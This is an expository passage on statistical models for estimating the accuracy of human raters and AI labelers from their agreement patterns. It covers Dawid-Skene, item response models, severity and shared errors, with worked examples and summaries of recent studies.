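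Known labels are another source of information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to only two AI classifiers, but takes the starting values from 400 human labels that it treats as correct. It also assumes that the classifiers are right more often than wrong. The results therefore depend partly on that assumption and on the quality of the 400 labels.

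### The mirror-image solution

Even with three parties, two opposite sets of accuracies fit the labels equally well. In the 1,000-comparison example, the raters could be right 82% of the time and the AI labeler 91%, or the raters could be right 18% of the time and the AI labeler 9%. Swapping the names of the true labels turns one solution into the other, so statisticians call this label switching.

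Hui and Walter choose between the solutions by assuming that the standard test is of some use, meaning that its two error rates add up to less than 100%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same condition to repeated judgments by a single AI labeler. The smallest model in the study accepted 79% of the wrong answers it checked and rejected 12% of the right ones. It meets the condition because it was slightly more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. A stricter condition, that each error rate be below 50%, would have excluded it.

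*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) instead picks the solution that agrees better with majority votes. This works unless most of the parties are usually wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones if too many annotators are consistently wrong. A few comparisons with known labels would show which solution is correct.

### Ranking models with three or more scores

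*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses an easier problem, which is ranking models correctly without knowing the AI labeler's accuracy. Many developers need only this ranking, because they just want to know which of several models is best. Suppose an AI labeler marks each answer good or bad. If it has the same confusion matrix for every model and is more likely to approve good answers than bad ones, the model with more approved answers also has more good ones. The ranking is then correct even if the labeler makes many mistakes and its error rates are unknown.

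With three or more possible scores, this no longer holds. Consider two models whose answers an AI labeler scores from 1 to 3.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, scores given | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Model B, scores given | 35% | 45% | 20% | 1.85 |
| Model A, true scores if the labeler is harsh | 40% | 0% | 60% | 2.20 |
| Model B, true scores if the labeler is harsh | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.30 |

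If the labeler makes no mistakes, Model A is better. But Model B is better if the labeler is harsh and marks half of the answers that deserve a 3 down to 2, and half of those that deserve a 2 down to 1. Both explanations fit the scores, and both assume the labeler treats the two models alike. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding more questions or more AI labelers can't settle which model is better if researchers look only at how often each labeler gives each score.

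The Dawid-Skene model avoids this limit by also using data on which labelers agree on which items, but it assumes that the labelers' errors are independent. Vossler and colleagues instead calculate how the rankings would change under different assumptions about the AI labelers. The rankings were robust to these changes on SummEval and on GPQA, a set of science questions, but not on the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH. Preference labels have two levels, or three if the form includes a tie option.

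### Whether the AI labeler should help define the truth

The 1,000-comparison example uses the AI labeler's own choices to estimate its accuracy, which causes no bias if errors are conditionally independent. The usual shortcuts, which treat agreement as accuracy, are worse. The AI labeler's estimated accuracy is 91%, but it matches a single rater on only 76% of comparisons, and it matches both raters on 87% of the 700 comparisons where they agree. It matches the majority of all three parties 91% of the time, but only by coincidence does this equal its estimated accuracy. Each rater matches the same majority 85% of the time, three points above their estimated accuracy.

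The Dawid-Skene model can mislead because it treats whatever best explains the parties' agreement as the truth. If researchers fit it to two human raters and five similar AI labelers, the estimated "true label" may be the AI labelers' shared view, and the raters will then seem to make many mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share too much training data for anyone to assume their errors are independent, and that without this assumption researchers can calculate only a range of possible accuracies.

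With at least three raters per comparison, researchers can leave the AI labeler out when they estimate the raters' accuracies. Suppose the model estimates that each of three raters is right 82% of the time, which makes their majority right about 91% of the time. If the AI labeler matches that majority on 84% of comparisons, its edge (twice its accuracy, minus 1) is 0.68 / 0.82, or 0.83, so its accuracy is also about 91%. Reporting the 84% agreement rate as its accuracy would count the majority's mistakes against the AI labeler.

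The model is worth fitting both with and without the AI labeler. If the raters' estimated accuracies change a lot between the two fits, the AI labeler probably makes some of the same mistakes as one or more of the raters.

Neither approach helps if there is no single true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) fits the model to people's judgments of whether content was safe, and treats their disagreement as worth preserving. The model estimated that raters recognized "truly safe" content only 50% to 61% of the time, but many of the supposed mistakes may have been sincere opinions.

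### Sparse labels and pooled matrices

A comparison with one label provides no evidence about anyone's accuracy, and most comparisons in OpenAI's training data had only one. Adding an AI label to each would show which raters agree with the AI most often, and so which are more accurate, but not how accurate any rater is. To estimate that, at least some comparisons need labels from two raters and the AI. The raters don't all have to judge the same comparisons, because the model extends easily to missing labels, as the user's guide for the statistical software Stan explains.

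If many raters each judge only a few comparisons, their separate matrices will be unreliable. Researchers can instead estimate one pooled matrix for all raters. If they assign two randomly chosen raters to each comparison, this matrix describes the average rater, which is often enough to compare human raters with an AI labeler. A hierarchical model still estimates a matrix for each rater but pulls it toward the group's average, most strongly for raters with few labels.

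More categories also require more data. On a five-point scale, each party's matrix has 25 entries, 20 of which are free to vary. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that one dataset used to validate AI labelers has only 360 chatbot answers, or about 14 per entry. Ahn shows that the Dawid-Skene model needs several times as many items as a model that treats the scores as ordered, even when both models are correct. Dawid and Skene had the same difficulty. Their model of the anaesthetists' ratings had 63 unknowns, so they checked its stability by removing some of the anaesthetists or patients.

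### Priors and starting points

A prior keeps estimates away from 0% and 100% by acting like a few imaginary labels added to the real ones. Pullin and colleagues' software adds eight imaginary labels for each true label, 60% of them correct. If a rater is right on all eight comparisons that the first output won, this prior reduces the estimate from 100% to about 80%. The Stan guide suggests five correct labels and one wrong one when there are two categories, which would give 93%. With 800 comparisons instead of eight, the two priors would give nearly the same estimate.

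These calculations treat the true labels as known, so they only approximate the prior's effect in the full model. Researchers who have shuffled the order of the outputs can also fix the share of first-output wins at 50%, which removes one unknown.

EM can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Researchers should therefore run it from several starting points, including the majority vote, and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. They should not start by assuming that every party is right half the time, because every label would then be uninformative and the estimates would never move. Bayesian software also uses several starting points, but some runs may settle on the mirror-image solution. Researchers need to align the runs before averaging them, because combining runs that put a rater's accuracy at 82% with runs that put it at 18% may make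 the rater appear to be guessing.

### How well the model works on real data

The main alternative to the model is majority vote. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) tested both on four datasets with expert reference labels. The choice of method made almost no difference on two of them. The table shows how often each method matched the expert label on the other two.

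| Dataset | Majority vote | One matrix for everyone | Dawid-Skene | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 90% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Phrase Detectives, an online language game | 88% | 87% | 94% | 89% |

The Dawid-Skene model clearly did best on Phrase Detectives, where a few skilled players gave most of the labels and many weaker players gave the rest. The hierarchical model did worse there, probably because it pulled its estimates for both groups toward an average that fit neither. Majority vote weights careless and skilled players equally.

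Paun and colleagues also checked how well each method estimated the annotators' accuracy, which is closer to the purpose of validating an AI labeler. They compared the estimates with each annotator's rate of agreement with the experts. The correlation was 0.78 for majority vote and 0.89 for Dawid-Skene on the sentence task, and 0.77 and 0.88 on Phrase Detectives. But Dawid-Skene can fit a small dataset too closely. On the smallest dataset, with 177 items, it predicted new labels less well than the model with one matrix for all annotators.

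The gains can be smaller with AI labelers. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested several methods on pairs of answers where the correct choice was known. On JudgeBench, with 38 AI labelers and 350 pairs, Dawid-Skene was correct on 70.9% of pairs and majority vote on 70.4%. On RewardBench, with 104 labelers and 2,985 pairs, the figures were 92.7% and 90.2%. Using known labels to pick the three best labelers raised accuracy on JudgeBench to 80.3%.

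The model was also badly overconfident. Li measured this with log loss, which penalizes a method heavily for giving the correct answer a low probability. Lower scores are better. On JudgeBench, majority vote scored 0.57 and Dawid-Skene scored 1.68, which is worse than the 0.69 a method would get by answering "50%" every time. Shared errors are a likely reason. The 38 labelers came from only nine families of models, but Dawid-Skene treats their errors as independent, so when many of them make the same mistake, it gives the wrong answer a probability close to 100%.

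## Allowing for hard comparisons with item response models

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a party is equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison with the same true label, however close the two outputs are. If difficulty varies, its estimates can be too high and too confident, even if the parties share no biases.

Suppose three parties label 1,000 comparisons. All three are always right on the 500 obvious ones. On the other 500, which are close, each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, so each party's overall accuracy is 80%. Any two of them agree on 76% of comparisons, and the three-party formula estimates an accuracy of 86% from that agreement rate.

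| Labels | Comparisons | Majority right, according to the model | Majority actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 640 | 99.6% | 95% |
| Two against one | 360 | 86% | 60% |

In this example, raters disagree only when the pair is close, but the model cannot represent this. It still reproduces every count exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem. Differences in difficulty may therefore be another reason, besides shared errors, that Dawid-Skene was overconfident in Li's tests.

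### From exam questions to labels

Exam designers have a similar problem, because a student's percentage depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped curve that turns a gap between two reward-model scores into a probability. A student has a 50% chance of answering correctly if their ability equals the difficulty, 73% if it is one unit higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

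The Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong students from weak ones equally well. A common extension gives each question a discrimination, a, which multiplies the gap:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

If a badly worded question has a discrimination of 0.5, students one unit above its difficulty answer correctly 62% of the time, and students one unit below it do so 38% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, those figures are 88% and 12%.

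Preference labels differ from exam answers in two ways. Examiners have an answer key, but nobody has one for preferences. Also, a student's chance on a very hard question can approach zero, while a rater who can't tell two outputs apart will still be right about half the time. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, accounts for both differences. It treats the true label as unobserved, as Dawid-Skene does, and multiplies ability by easiness:

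P(correct) = σ(ability × easiness)

Easiness is always positive. As it approaches zero, everyone's chance of being right approaches 50%. A party with an ability of zero is guessing, and one with a negative ability is usually wrong. The table shows the chance of a correct label for two raters and two pairs.

| | Easy pair (easiness 2) | Hard pair (easiness 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rater (ability 2) | 98% | 62% |
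| Weak rater (ability 0.5) | 73% | 53% |

Suppose the strong rater prefers one output and two weak raters prefer the other. In GLAD, each label changes the log-odds of the true label by ability times easiness. On the easy pair, the strong rater contributes 4 and the weak raters contribute 1 each, so the strong rater is right with probability σ(4 − 2), or 88%. On the hard pair, the probability is 56%. If both outputs are equally likely to be better before we see the labels, easiness affects how confident we should be in the winner but not which output wins, because it multiplies every vote by the same amount.

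GLAD estimates how easy each comparison is, but it cannot do so reliably from only a few labels per comparison. Researchers can pull these estimates toward the average, as the hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene does for raters. The estimated mix of easy and hard pairs is then more trustworthy than the estimate for any one pair. GLAD also gives each party a single ability, so it cannot represent a bias toward the response shown first.

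### Difficulty as a gap in quality

GLAD does not explain why a pair is easy. The Bradley-Terry model does, by giving each output a latent quality, s. The larger the gap between two outputs, the more often people choose the better one. Stiennon and colleagues' formula for training a reward model has this form. Researchers can add a discrimination, γ, for each labeler:

P(X preferred) = σ(γ(s_X − s_Y))

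This is GLAD with the size of the gap as the easiness and γ as the ability. The true label is the output with the higher quality.

The model is most useful when outputs appear in several comparisons. If X clearly beats Y, and Y narrowly beats Z, then X should beat Z, and the model estimates the gap between any two outputs using all the comparisons that involve them. If each output appears in only one comparison, the gap between the two outputs compared is as hard to estimate as GLAD's easiness parameter.

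In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this model to rank chatbots. They estimate a quality score for each chatbot and a discrimination for each AI labeler, without human labels. Doubling every score and halving every discrimination would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale by making the logarithms of the discriminations sum to zero. The chatbots must also differ in quality, because if they were all equally good, even an excellent labeler would look like it was guessing.

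Treating all labelers as equally discriminating distorts the scores. Suppose one labeler has a discrimination of 2, another has 0.5, and each judges half the comparisons. Overall, the better chatbot wins 75% of the time when the score gap is 1 and 91% when it is 3. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate that the second gap is about twice the first, although it is three times as large.

More data does not remove this bias. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. The intervals from the model with separate discriminations contained the true scores about 95% of the time.

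The researchers also used ten AI labelers to rank 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers. Allowing for differences between labelers raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its score of 0.728 was practically tied with the runner-up's 0.725.

Xu and colleagues also report narrower confidence intervals, with an average width of 0.185 instead of 0.211 in a test on 45 chatbots. Such comparisons depend on the scale of the scores. On Chatbot Arena, the average width fell from 0.278 to 0.264, but the intervals became wider relative to the distance between the best and worst chatbots, which fell from 1.9 to 1.3.

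A labeler's accuracy depends on both its discrimination and the quality gaps between the paired outputs in the dataset. A labeler with a discrimination of 2 is right on 98% of pairs with a gap of 2 and 62% of pairs with a gap of 0.25. Its accuracy is 80% on an even mix of these pairs and 71% if three-quarters of them have the smaller gap. A developer could use this calculation to predict how accurate a labeler validated on an old model's outputs will be on a newer model's outputs, if those are closer in quality. The discrimination has to be estimated from scores for individual outputs rather than whole chatbots, because a weaker chatbot sometimes gives the better answer.

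### Separating harshness from skill

Labelers who give scores can differ in harshness as well as skill. The graded response model separates the two. In the version that Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, a labeler forms an impression of a summary that equals its latent quality, θ, plus random noise. The labeler then gives the score whose band contains that impression. On a five-point scale, four thresholds separate the bands. If β_k is the threshold for a score of k, then

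P(score of at least k) = σ(α(θ − β_k))

The discrimination, α, is higher when the noise is smaller. A labeler with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 has a 73% chance of giving a summary of quality 1 a score of at least 4, and a 27% chance of giving it a 5, so the probability of exactly 4 is 46%. The average score is 3.95. A harsher labeler, with the same discrimination but every threshold one unit higher, would give the same summary an average score of 3.00.

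Choi and colleagues used the model to test whether small changes to the instructions affect AI labelers. They gave seven labelers the original instructions and three altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds, like a question on an exam, but all four shared one latent quality for each output.

A labeler had to meet two conditions. The spread of latent quality among outputs with the same score could vary by no more than 10% from one version to another, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to come from real differences rather than estimation error. On SummEval, only 9 of 28 labeler-criterion pairs met both conditions. GPT-4o met them on relevance, consistency and fluency but not on coherence.

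A labeler can pass this test and still be inaccurate. All four versions of the instructions go to the same AI model, so the estimated quality reflects only how that model rates the output. When the labelers scored images, by this measure between 80% and 96% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences, but the labelers' scores had almost no correlation with people's scores.

Choi and colleagues also compare the distribution of quality estimates from each AI labeler with the distribution from people. This test is weak on its own, because a labeler that reversed the human ranking could produce a very similar distribution.

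Many-facet Rasch analysis gives every labeler the same discrimination and estimates only its severity, or harshness. For two neighboring scores, c and c + 1, the model is

log(P(c + 1) / P(c)) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of the step

The last term is the difficulty of moving from c to c + 1, which is the same for every labeler. Because the model has fewer unknowns per labeler, it can estimate severity from less data, but it gives careless labelers as much weight as careful ones.

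In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used this method on 12 AI labelers from four companies. They scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows four of the labelers.

| AI labeler | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 points | 0.50 |
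| Nova 2 Lite | −23 points | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 points | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 points | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the harshest labelers differed by 219 points, or 2.72 units on the model's scale. Yet all 12 labelers' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting a constant does not change a correlation. The 219-point difference does not depend on the human scores, but how harsh the labelers were by the exam's own standards is uncertain, because the human scores came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters.

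Sunkavalli compared AI labelers with trained human raters on 1,400 English essays, each scored by two people. The human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI labelers' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 labelers with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so the study also compares standard deviations. By that measure, the labelers' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

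A new version of a labeler can also be much harsher than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched versions halfway through a project could mistake the lower scores for a drop in quality.

Correcting for severity removes only part of the error. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to shift each labeler's scores to the human average, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. With only ten essays, it fell to 167. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which a constant shift can't remove. Averaging repeated scores from the same labeler made the scores more stable but not much more accurate.

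Severity matters less for preference labels. If the same labeler scores both outputs, constant harshness lowers both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher. Severity does matter if developers keep only outputs that score above a threshold, or if different labelers score the two outputs.

Position bias is the closest equivalent for comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, it is a constant added to the gap in favor of one position. Suppose a labeler has a discrimination of 1 and a position bias of 0.5. When the gap is 2, the labeler picks the better output 92% of the time if it is in the favored position and 82% otherwise. When the gap is 0.25, those figures are 68% and 44%. Position bias therefore has more effect on close pairs, which a single confusion matrix for all comparisons cannot show.

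### Classes compared with a continuous scale

These models differ in what they treat as true and in how much data they need.

| Model | What is true | Estimated for each party | Also estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | One of several classes | A full confusion matrix | Share of each class |
| GLAD | One of several classes | Ability | Easiness of each comparison |
| Bradley-Terry with discrimination | Which output has higher quality | Discrimination | Quality of each output |
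| Graded response | A position on a continuous scale | Discrimination and thresholds | Quality of each output |
| Many-facet Rasch | A position on a continuous scale | Severity | Quality, criteria and steps |

In the Bradley-Terry model, choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal outputs is a mistake, but a much smaller one than choosing a clearly worse output. Dawid-Skene and GLAD count both simply as wrong labels. The larger mistakes probably do more harm when the labels are used to train a reward model, so two AI labelers with the same accuracy may not be equally useful.

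On a five-point scale, the graded response model estimates only five numbers for each party, while Dawid-Skene estimates 20. For one set of five simulated labelers, Ahn calculates that Dawid-Skene needs about 3.6 times as many items for the same accuracy on a three-point scale and 12 times as many on a five-point scale. Ahn assumes here that quality has as many levels as the scale has points.

With two categories, a confusion matrix and an item response model each have two free parameters per labeler, which in the item response model are a discrimination and a threshold. Developers who collect two-way preference labels therefore save no data by replacing the matrix with an item response model. The model is worth using only if the comparisons vary enough in difficulty to matter.

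If quality is continuous, Dawid-Skene also has an error that more data cannot remove, because it sorts summaries into a few classes and treats all the summaries in a class as equally good. Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between estimated and true quality. With unlimited data, Dawid-Skene's accuracy stays 0.002 to 0.004 below the best possible value for five simulated labelers and at least 0.05 below it for 40. The shortfall grows because a larger panel could distinguish between summaries within a class, but the model cannot use that information.

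With small panels, the error from estimating so many numbers matters more than this permanent error. Ahn's method, AGORA, is a version of the graded response model that also uses the correlations between criteria. The table shows correlations with experts' scores on SummEval, averaged over 100 randomly chosen panels of five AI labelers.

| Method | 50 summaries | 1,600 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 | 0.543 |
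| GLAD | 0.510 | 0.537 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 |

Dawid-Skene does almost as well as AGORA when given the full dataset. GLAD does slightly worse than a simple average, but it is at a disadvantage in this test because it ignores the order of the five scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of how GLAD would do on two-way preferences.

More data would not correct the estimate in the example at the start of this section either. With a million comparisons in the same proportions, Dawid-Skene would still estimate 86% accuracy for parties who are right 80% of the time.

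### Whether people and AI labelers find the same items hard

GLAD assumes that a comparison is equally easy for everyone, apart from differences in ability. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested a similar idea on SummEval. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the scores of the three experts and five crowdworkers, and another to the scores of 17 AI labelers. For each summary and criterion, they measured "residual hardness", the average distance between the actual scores and the scores the model predicted.

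People and AI labelers agreed moderately about quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which items were hard, with a correlation of 0.15. AI labelers had more trouble with consistency, while people had more trouble with coherence. The researchers counted an item as hard for a group of labelers if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI labelers |
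|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Combining experts and crowdworkers is questionable, since their average scores barely correlate. Cong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the experts and the seven largest AI labelers. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness. Noise probably explains some of that weakness, because an average over three experts is an imprecise measure of hardness. The experts had also revised their largest disagreements, which may have hidden some items that were hard for them.

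Residual hardness also differs from ordinary difficulty. The model gives each summary one overall quality for all four criteria, so a summary that is good on one criterion and bad on another can seem hard even if everyone agrees about it. For example, the low fluency score of the summary with the words "caught on camera camera camera" would also lower its predicted score for consistency, which the experts rated as perfect. Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness may reflect features that the model leaves out.

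The study is therefore weak evidence that people and AI labelers struggle with different items. If they do, the three-party formula can even rank the two groups in the wrong order. Suppose two raters are always right on the obvious half of a dataset and right 60% of the time on the other half, while an AI labeler is right 90% of the time on both halves. The raters agree with each other on 76% of comparisons, and the AI labeler agrees with each of them on 74%.

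| | True accuracy | Estimate from the three-party formula |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater | 80% | 86% |
| AI labeler | 90% | 83% |

The raters agree more often than expected from their accuracy because they are right on the same obvious comparisons. The formula therefore overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the AI labeler's. If researchers knew that the raters' accuracy was 80%, the two-party formula would give the correct 90% for the AI labeler. A model with separate easiness estimates for people and AI labelers could also avoid this error, but it would need several labels from each group on every comparison.

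### Choosing a model

For two-way preference labels, Dawid-Skene is a reasonable starting point. GLAD is worth trying if some comparisons seem harder than others, and Bradley-Terry if outputs appear in several comparisons. For scores, the graded response model allows for differences in raters' skill and harshness, while many-facet Rasch analysis is simpler and suits small datasets.

Researchers can compare models by how well they predict labels that were not used to fit them. They remove perhaps 20% of the labels, fit each model to the rest, and choose the model that gives the removed labels the highest average log probability. A model with too many unknowns usually does poorly on this test because it fits chance patterns in the remaining labels. Ahn uses this method to choose between versions of AGORA for comparisons, including whether to allow ties. Researchers should remove individual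 labels and keep the others on the same comparison, because the labels kept are the only evidence of how hard that comparison is.

They should also check whether the chosen model predicts the right pattern of agreement. Suppose a fourth party with the same accuracies joins the three in the opening example. The table compares the actual splits with those that Dawid-Skene's estimate of 86% would predict.

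| Split | Predicted comparisons | Actual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 549 | 578 |
| Three against one | 365 | 250 |
| Two against two | 86 | 173 |

There are more unanimous comparisons than the model predicts and twice as many even splits as it predicts, which suggests a mix of easy and hard pairs. If the even splits usually have two human raters on one side and two AI labelers on the other, the two groups probably have different preferences.

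Researchers can also do the same check within levels of difficulty. They could group pairs by how confident a separate rater was, or by which models wrote the outputs, and compare predicted with observed agreement in each group. The grouping should not use the labels the model is meant to predict. Otherwise, the "easy" group would show high agreement simply because the researchers had selected comparisons on which people agreed.

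A model can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing, especially if all the labels come from AI systems. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* fits a latent scale to AI labelers' preferences and describes it as their consensus, not as a measure of correctness. On Chatbot Arena, the majority of a panel of 17 AI labelers differed from the reference label on 34% of all comparisons and on 20% of the half that the paper's method rated most trustworthy. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers, the majority was wrong on 23% of all items and 6% of the most trustworthy half. Human mistakes may explain some of the mismatches on Chatbot Arena, but they can't explain the MMLU errors if the answer key is right.

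As with Dawid-Skene, the fitted scale can reflect the AI labelers' shared view rather than the truth, so a labeler may have high discrimination only because it shares the panel's preferences. Researchers with enough human labels can fit the scale to those labels alone and then estimate each AI labeler's discrimination on it. A labeler with high discrimination on the AI panel's scale but low discrimination on the human one has probably learned preferences that the human raters do not share.

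## When raters and AI labelers make the same mistakes

If a misleading cue causes two raters and an AI labeler to make the same wrong choice, their labels look like a correct unanimous verdict. Neither the Dawid-Skene model nor the item response models can detect such mistakes, so shared errors can make both the raters and the AI labeler look more accurate than they are.

### Four explanations for the same labels

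In the earlier example, two raters and an AI labeler judged 1,000 comparisons. All three agreed on 610, the AI labeler was the only dissenter on 90, and each rater was the only dissenter on 150. If their errors are independent, each rater is right 82% of the time and the AI labeler 91%.

Now suppose that in 100 of these comparisons, the worse summary is longer and better written but gets an important fact wrong, and all three parties choose it. Suppose also that errors are independent on the other 900. The 100 shared errors are among the 610 unanimous comparisons, so all three parties agree on 510 of the other 900. The raters agree with each other on 600 of the 900, and the AI labeler agrees with each rater on 660. The three-party formula then gives accuracies of 79% for the raters and 90% for the AI labeler on those 900. Since all three are wrong on the other 100, their overall accuracies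 are 71% for the raters and 81% for the AI labeler.

Other patterns of shared error also produce exactly the same counts.

| Who makes the same mistakes | Each rater's accuracy | AI labeler's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 82% | 91% |
| All three parties, on 100 comparisons | 71% | 81% |
| Only the two raters, on 50 comparisons | 76% | 99% |
| The AI labeler and one rater, on 100 comparisons | 84% | 80% |

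If both raters misread an instruction that the AI labeler followed, the AI labeler could be almost perfect. In the last row, the AI labeler shares 50 mistakes with Rater 1 and another 50 with Rater 2. The raters are then more accurate than the AI labeler, although the usual calculation estimates that they are nine points less accurate.

We cannot tell which explanation is right from three parties' labels alone. The labels give just enough counts to estimate each party's accuracy, so they cannot also determine the share of comparisons with a shared error.

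A fourth party provides spare counts, which can show that there are too many unanimous comparisons but not why. Suppose the 100 comparisons had been so obvious that everyone chose correctly, rather than so misleading that everyone chose wrongly. If each position holds the better output half the time, both cases produce the same labels, however many parties there are. However, the raters' accuracy would be 81% in the obvious case and 71% in the misleading one. Telling the two cases apart requires known answers or a party that does not fall for the cue.

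### Cues that sway people and AI labelers

Surface features seem to influence people's choices between summaries. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied 5,000 of OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. They recorded features of each summary, such as its length, fluency and number of invented facts, using GPT-4 for those that required judgment. They counted each feature of the preferred summary as winning against every feature found only in the other summary, then used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each feature's strength from these results.

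Raters most favored summaries that served the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. Being unambiguous, matching the post's style and being fluent all ranked above having no invented facts, which came seventh, just ahead of being very long. Raters most disliked summaries with many invented facts, but a single invented fact had little effect. Their preference for longer summaries was clearer with news articles.

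These rankings suggest that raters can prefer a fluent summary with one wrong fact to a clumsy but accurate one, which is an error if the developer's definition puts accuracy first. They do not prove that raters made mistakes, because a longer summary may be better for covering more, and the effects of features that often occur together are hard to separate.

AI labelers could learn the same habits, because developers train many language models on human preferences. Hu and colleagues warn that unbalanced comparisons can build biases into a reward model. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a 12.9% bias toward longer responses in people and a 17.3% bias in AI labelers. This shows a similar tendency in both groups, but not that they made the same mistakes on the same pairs.

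Some biases are much stronger in AI labelers than in human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of one plain-prose version and one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI labelers chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The people judged only 30 pairs, so their figure is imprecise, but human raters could probably help expose this bias.

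### How often AI labelers err together

There is stronger evidence that AI labelers share errors with one another. Researchers mark each labeler's answers as right or wrong and calculate the correlation between two labelers' errors, φ. If k labelers have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI labelers. By this formula, the ten together are worth about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate labelers, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the researchers ignored shared errors.

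*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding similarly correlated models could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli also calculated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the models had kept their error rates but voted independently.

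| Task | Predicted accuracy if independent | Actual accuracy of panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing between two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing between two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

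The panel fell 8 to 22 points short on the three language tasks and 7 points short on preference pairs. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with an expected 0.02% if their errors were independent. The Dawid-Skene model was 70.7% accurate on MNLI, slightly worse than majority vote.

The correct answer in the three language tasks was the majority view of 100 people. If the models consistently read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people, this method counts the difference as a shared error. Ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's prediction also allows for difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed. But Cong and colleagues found almost no relation between which summaries people find hard and which ones AI labelers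 find hard, so some of the shortfall may come from items that are hard only for AI models.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. On MNLI, the correlation was only about 0.05 higher within a family than across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Groups of ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

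*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI labeler, language models and specialized "decision models", agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Both kinds may have applied the instructions too literally, but the study could not separate this from other causes, including disagreement among the human raters.

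An AI labeler can also share errors with the model it is evaluating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI labelers marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. They therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

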